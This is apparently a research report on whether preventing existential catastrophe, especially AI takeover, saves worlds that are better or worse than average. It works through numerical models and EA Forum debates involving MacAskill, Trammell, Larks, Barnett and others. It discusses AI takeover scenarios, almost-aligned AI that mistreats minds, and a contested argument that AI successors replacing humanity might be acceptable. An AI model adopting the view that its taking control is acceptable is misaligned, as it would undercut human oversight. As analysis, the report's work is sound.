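The supplement assumes that F is positive, so that raising S does good. But in the footnote about later danger, MacAskill and Trammell say that F could plausibly be negative in saved worlds while remaining positive overall. Worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also be worlds where people or AI systems make terrible threats, or where there is astronomical suffering. Preventing the catastrophe would then do harm, which is the strong conclusion of the 2018 post.

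A small change to the example is enough to reach the strong conclusion. If F in the badly-run world is −1% instead of 1%, the worlds saved are worth exactly zero on average, although the average over both states is 9%. If F is any lower, preventing catastrophe is harmful. With the milder risks of 15% and 25%, F in the badly-run world would have to be below −11.4% for this to happen. So the strong conclusion also depends heavily on how concentrated the risk is.

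JackM concluded that promoting flourishing is much more robustly good than promoting survival. Ben West replied that this is less true in practice. For instance, giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from harm, but these minds could soon outnumber humans and take power. To West, preventing extinction often seemed like one of the most robust things we can do. MacAskill agreed with JackM's core point but accepted that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be far from robust.

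### What to work on

The supplement gives a separate reason why some survival work may be worth less than it seems. If humans die out, other species on Earth might evolve to build a civilisation, or aliens might settle the space we would have used. This lowers the stakes of a pandemic that kills only humans, compared with a catastrophe that destroys all complex life.

MacAskill and Trammell compare priorities by the size of each problem, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra work would make. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and the US government's usual figures imply that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. Rohin Shah objected that people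 often fail to act on their own interests when this takes foresight, so a strong wish to survive may not lead them to put much effort into it.

Tractability, or how much progress extra work would make, is the weak point. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable and call this their least certain estimate. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research, but rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds usually require governments to agree. Work on flourishing may also not produce results before superintelligent AI arrives. However, they recall that work on AI takeover seemed hopeless early on, and that they were wrong to be so sceptical.

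MacAskill and Trammell conclude that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival, which is more cautious than their numbers imply. If neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, as they say, flourishing still has a hundredfold advantage in scale, even before the discount on saved worlds. Their conclusion could therefore hold without Trammell's argument. It would fail if work on flourishing turned out to be thousands of times less tractable, and MacAskill's lead essay gives doubts about tractability as the reason for not ranking flourishing higher.

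### The later case against Bostrom's rule

MacAskill and Guive Assadi returned to the subject in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which rejects Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that surviving futures can differ greatly in value, and that actions now can have lasting effects on which of them we get. They thank Trammell for extended discussion but don't use his argument about saved worlds. In their main example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government although the loss is larger than the gain. The government itself makes the future worse, whereas Trammell's argument applies even to an effort that changes only whether the catastrophe happens.

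The paper's formula could accommodate Trammell's argument. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do, with 0 marking their values without the action and 1 their values with it:

gain = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Existential impact values extra survival at K₀, the ordinary average over surviving futures, with no discount. In the example of the well-run and badly-run worlds, an effort that removes a tenth of the risk in each has an existential impact of 0.24% of the best feasible future. But most of the additional surviving worlds are badly run, which lowers the average value of surviving futures, so the effort's trajectory impact is −0.20%. The true gain is the sum of the two, only 0.04%, even though the effort makes no individual world worse.

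*Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, says that nothing in the paper's argument makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. However, the discount in the 2025 supplement does lower that absolute value wherever it applies.

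## Is a world saved from AI catastrophe better or worse than average?

The examples in Trammell's 2018 post were wars and asteroids. Within three days, a commenter guessed that careful analysis would favour work on AI risk over work on nuclear risk. The commenter also expected the analysis to count against some approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims we intend), because those approaches might produce an "almost aligned" AI.

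The commenter called this a quick guess and gave no reasons for favouring AI. One possible reason is that a deliberate nuclear war requires people who are willing to kill millions, whereas engineers could lose control of an AI system just because the technical problem was hard. A world saved from AI might therefore be closer to average than one saved from nuclear war. But preventing nuclear war has benefits that don't depend on this argument. MacAskill noted in 2025 that such a war would destroy many of the leading democracies, leaving a less democratic world even if humanity survived.

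An AI system that cares about nothing we value might leave an empty future, worth about zero, while an almost aligned system, with nearly the right aims, might fill the future with minds and treat them horribly. Suppose an alignment method makes the empty future ten percentage points less likely, a good future worth 100 eight points more likely, and an almost aligned future two points more likely. The method then does harm on balance if the almost aligned future is worth less than −400. This worry goes beyond Trammell's point because the method changes what the future contains as well as whether there is one.

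In January 2022 Lukas Gloor suggested another use for the reasoning. Alignment research makes little difference if alignment is so easy that everyone manages it, or so hard that nobody can. It matters most when the difficulty is between these extremes, and in those worlds, Gloor wrote, some people would build misaligned AI without the researchers' help. The research should therefore be worth more when combined with efforts to spread a safety mindset and build leading coalitions of safety-minded research teams.

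### Would a saved world be badly run?

MacAskill and Trammell's discount assumes that a world in great danger is probably badly run in other ways too. MacAskill made the link to AI more explicit in the discussion of his post, where he argued that most people will almost never do something they know has a 5% chance of killing them. So if the risk from AI is high, he reasoned, many company employees, politicians and advisers must be failing catastrophically at pursuing their own interests.

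David Mathers doubted that this follows. A company that refuses to take a risk rarely stops other companies from taking it, so sensible people can end up in a tragedy of the commons, especially if one leading company is too optimistic about safety. Someone who cares enormously about reaching superintelligence first might also think the risk is worth taking. Rohin Shah agreed that a group can fail in this way without most of its members being irrational.

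These replies make high risk weaker evidence of stupidity, but a tragedy of the commons is still a failure of coordination. MacAskill's argument can still hold if poor coordination also leads to a poor future.

Larks, another commenter, questioned this, arguing that competition between scientists, companies and countries has been among the most positive forces in human development and also drives AI risk. A world under a single all-powerful authority might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. The worlds we save from AI would then be unusually competitive, and might be very good. Mathers objected that capitalism also depends on extensive coordination, within firms and through the rule of law. Larks replied that the argument was about competition between large groups, and Mathers accepted this.

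MacAskill largely agreed about the history but thought its relevance to the future was "at best very murky". Liberal democracies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, but this may no longer set them apart in a world with advanced AI. They also help people with different aims avoid conflict, but people may be able to design future minds, and MacAskill suspects we could avoid conflict without liberal democracy. He added that today's decentralised society may not be very good, given how it treats animals and handles existential risk.

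More surprisingly, he argues that our fear of autocracy may mislead us about the distant future. If value rises in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best future can be better than the certainty of an acceptable one. And if a future's value is the product of its scores on many dimensions, its expected value is higher when those scores rise or fall together, as they might under a single decision-maker.

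Suppose each dimension has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.1. With two dimensions, the expected product is 0.30 if they are independent and 0.51 if they always have the same score. With ten, the figures are 0.0025 and 0.50. But this comparison assumes that a single ruler is as likely to get each dimension right as a free society is. To match the free society's expected product, a ruler who gets either everything right or everything wrong needs about a 30% chance of getting everything right with two dimensions, but only a one in 400 chance with ten.

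Many people would put the chance for a dictator lower than 30%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) warns that extreme concentration of power probably selects for amoral or malevolent people, and that it reduces trade between people with different values and debate between different moral views. MacAskill felt torn and said he shared the usual preference for decentralised societies. His reasons weaken Larks's historical evidence, but they don't show that competition will make the future worse. Until someone shows that, Larks's objection seems serious.

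### More efficient algorithms

In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell describe another way saved worlds could be better than average. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a lot, AI systems may become dangerous sooner and faster, which makes takeover more likely. But the same computation could also produce more that is valuable, so if you prevent a takeover, you are more likely to be in a world with a lot to gain.

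Suppose that algorithms are equally likely to have high or low potential. With high potential, the risk of takeover is 30% and a surviving future is worth 20. With low potential, the risk is 10% and the future is worth 10. An effort that removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases saves three high-potential worlds for every low-potential one. The worlds it saves are worth 17.5 on average, compared with 14.4 for the worlds that would have survived anyway.

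MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker than the one from bad management, because it isn't clear how closely algorithmic potential is tied to either the danger or the value. The bonus is also limited. If the two states are equally likely and neither future is worse than nothing, saved worlds can't be worth more than twice the average over both states, even if high-potential worlds are a thousand times better. That's because high-potential worlds already have half the weight in the average. The discount for bad management has no such limit. The bonus could be much larger only if high potential were unlikely to begin with.

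### A problem that was solvable but unsolved

Ben West suggested that the effects might be unrelated. He wrote that much of his risk estimate depends on how hard alignment is and how likely we are to get a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Neither seems to be much evidence about whether the future will flourish.

MacAskill replied that we should also take into account that your work succeeded. If it did, alignment was possible, and other people could have reduced the risk but wouldn't have. He thought this pointed to "a pretty messed up world", because in a better one somebody would already have done it.

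An example with numbers invented for this report can test this. Alignment is easy in 30% of worlds, solvable with effort in 40% and impossible in 30%. Half the worlds at each level are well coordinated and have an F (flourishing) of 20%. The other half are poorly coordinated and have an F of 5%. The average F is 12.5%, and it is the same at every level of difficulty, as West suggests.

Your research can save a world from AI catastrophe only if alignment there is solvable but hard enough that the research is needed. If everything else is equal, the fact that alignment was solvable is no evidence about F. Whether a saved world is better or worse than average depends on which of the solvable worlds would have failed without you.

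| | Average F in saved worlds | Average F in worlds that survive without you |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated worlds solve the problem unaided; the others don't | 5% | 15.5% |
| The same, but competition reverses the two F values | 20% | 9.5% |
| Coordination doesn't affect who solves it | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first row is MacAskill's case and the second is Larks's. West would be right in the third, where a shortage of time or an unlucky choice of research programme might determine which worlds fail. So MacAskill's reply works only if being well run makes a world more likely to solve alignment by itself, and it supports his conclusion only if being well run is also good for the future.

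The first of these assumptions is plausible, but the rows use an exaggerated version of it. Suppose that coordinated worlds solve the problem unaided 80% of the time and poorly coordinated ones 40%. With the original F values, the average saved world then has an F of 8.75%, so the discount is much milder.

This still assumes that everyone uses your solution. If only a third of the poorly coordinated worlds that need it would adopt it, while all of the coordinated ones would, you save equal numbers of each. Average F in saved worlds is then 12.5%, and the discount disappears. It would still be better if careless companies used the research. Universal adoption makes the average saved world worse, but it raises the value of the research to 1.4% of the best feasible future, compared with 1.0% when most poorly coordinated worlds ignore it.

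Gloor's coalitions could get more developers to use the research and make the saved world better coordinated. If they achieved universal adoption and raised F to 20% in every world that the research saves, those rescues would be worth 3.2%, more than three times what the research achieves when it goes unused in most careless worlds.

West's other factor, the intelligence explosion, seems less independent of flourishing. According to Forethought's research note on timelines, a faster explosion makes AI takeover more likely, gives institutions less time to deal with other dangers, and makes it easier for one government or company to gain a decisive advantage. A world that needs saving because AI progress was very fast may therefore have a worse future, even if the people in charge are competent.

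The note also gives rough estimates of how the value of the future, if we avoid takeover, depends on when AI systems can fully automate AI research. The future is worth 30–50% more if this happens by the end of 2035 than if it happens by the end of 2027, and 55–90% more than if it happens by the end of 2045. The 2027 date is worse mainly because of the risk of extreme concentration of power, and the 2045 date mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's are likely to have more influence.

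Preventing takeover in the 2027 case is worth more than preventing it in the 2035 case only if you can remove about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points of risk. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, while funders probably do more good in the 2035 case because money takes time to spend well.

These differences are much smaller than the nineteenfold gap between well-run and badly run worlds in MacAskill and Trammell's example. Suppose the 2027 and 2035 cases are equally likely, with takeover risks of 30% and 15%, and the later future is worth 40% more. If an effort removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases, the worlds it saves are on average only about 7% worse than those that survive anyway.

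### When survival is unlikely

A surviving world is any world that avoids catastrophe, with or without your help. Work on survival matters only in the worlds it saves, but work on flourishing can help in every surviving world. If you think AI catastrophe is unlikely, most surviving worlds will look fairly ordinary. If you think it is almost certain, something unusual must have happened in the few that survive, such as a war that destroyed the chip factories or a frightening accident that led to a treaty.

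This makes it hard for a pessimist to plan for flourishing. Legal rights for digital minds are of little use if nobody can build the chips to run them. Giving governments more power over AI companies may help if survival came from a treaty, but could be disastrous if it came from a dictator who banned the research. The event that saved us may also undo earlier reforms. But we might survive for a less dramatic reason, such as one training run happening to go well, and the rest of the world could then be quite normal.

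If nearly every world is heading for catastrophe, as a pessimist believes, saved worlds may be more ordinary than worlds that would have survived anyway, because the doomed worlds are close to a fair sample of all worlds. In the 2025 model, F is 19% in well-run worlds and 1% in badly run ones. If their risks are raised to 90% and 99%, and an effort removes the same fraction of the risk in both, average F in saved worlds is 9.6%, close to the 10% average over all worlds. At the original risks, it is 1.9%.

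The worlds that survive without help have an average F of 17.4%, because ten times as many well-run worlds survive as badly run ones. Valuing extra survival at that average still overstates what the effort achieves, but by a factor of 1.8 rather than about six. The discount on saved worlds therefore gives the people most worried about AI less reason to change what they work on.

### What the catastrophe would have left behind

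The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what would have followed it. Trammell assumed that the aftermath would have roughly zero value. In a December 2021 comment on Trammell's post, TianyiQ asked which world gets "precluded", or avoided, and ranked four possibilities. The worst was a world where humans continue but fail to realise their potential for doing good. Next came a world where a pandemic has killed all humans and other intelligent species may have evolved in their place. Third was a world where unaligned AI has replaced us and may conquer the universe. The least bad was one where the Earth has blown apart, leaving no life.

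TianyiQ was very unsure of this order and didn't explain it. The order puts a lifeless Earth above every alternative, which is pessimistic about both our possible successors and us. Someone who expected a new intelligent species to do well would rank the pandemic above the lifeless Earth, and so would have less reason to prevent the pandemic.

An AI that spreads through space could be worse than an empty Earth, even if the AI feels nothing and has no value in itself. Forethought's supplement estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space in our absence, and an AI that fills space with worthless structures would get in their way. MacAskill and Trammell point out that Earth's effect on the universe would then be very negative, rather than zero.

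Some simplifying assumptions make it possible to compare the value of preventing extinction with the value of preventing a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value. The assumptions are that aliens would use resources as well as we would, that they would use a fraction A of our resources if we weren't there, and that they would split that fraction evenly with us, or with an AI, if they met us. Preventing extinction then gains a fraction 1 − A of the value we could have produced without aliens, and preventing the AI takeover gains 1 − A/2. If A is a half, these gains are 50% and 75%, so preventing the takeover is worth 1.5 times as much as preventing extinction.

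The gap matters more if saved worlds are worse than average. Suppose we would use resources only 1.9% as well as possible, as in the 2025 model's saved worlds, while aliens would reach 10%. With A still at a half, the universe is worth 3.9% if humanity survives, 5% if it dies out and 2.5% if the worthless AI takes over. Preventing the takeover still does good, but preventing extinction does harm, even though our own future is better than nothing. These results rest on guesses about aliens, and the comparison would change if aliens used resources as badly as we would.

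The AI systems that replace us might instead have valuable lives or projects. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed us would presumably build their own civilisation and might colonise space. Barnett concludes that the main long-run argument for delaying AI fails, and that we should weigh the danger to the eight billion people now alive against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one.

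Denkenberger, a commenter, replied that this works only if the future is worth almost exactly the same under AI systems as under humans, because with so much at stake, even a tiny proportional difference would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover may only delay the loss of human control, and the difference would then be very brief by cosmic standards. But Denkenberger pointed out that even if we were 99% likely to lose control eventually, the 1% chance of keeping it would still be enormously important.

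Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, supports Denkenberger on this point. They accept that the civilisation humans began would survive an AI revolution that killed every human. They write that if only the end of that civilisation had permanent effects, alignment would not be a priority for people trying to improve the far future. But they think other events could have permanent effects too. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against backups, so the goals of the first systems to take control might never change.

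If those goals do last, the value of preventing the catastrophe depends on how good they are. A saved world with an F of 1.9% is better than the AI civilisation that would have replaced it only if that civilisation would have achieved less than 1.9%. A low F in saved worlds therefore strengthens Barnett's case. But careless developers might also build AI systems with worse goals, which would make the AI civilisations in those same worlds less valuable too.

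People also disagree about whether an AI civilisation could be good. In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, Fin Moorhouse wrote that some people think a future run by AI successors would have none of what we care about, while others think a great future has to be radically different from humanity today.

Finally, an AI catastrophe might not leave any AI behind. Toby Tremlett noted in reply to Barnett that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can keep running without humans. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop. Preventing that would be worth about as much as preventing any other pandemic that kills every human.
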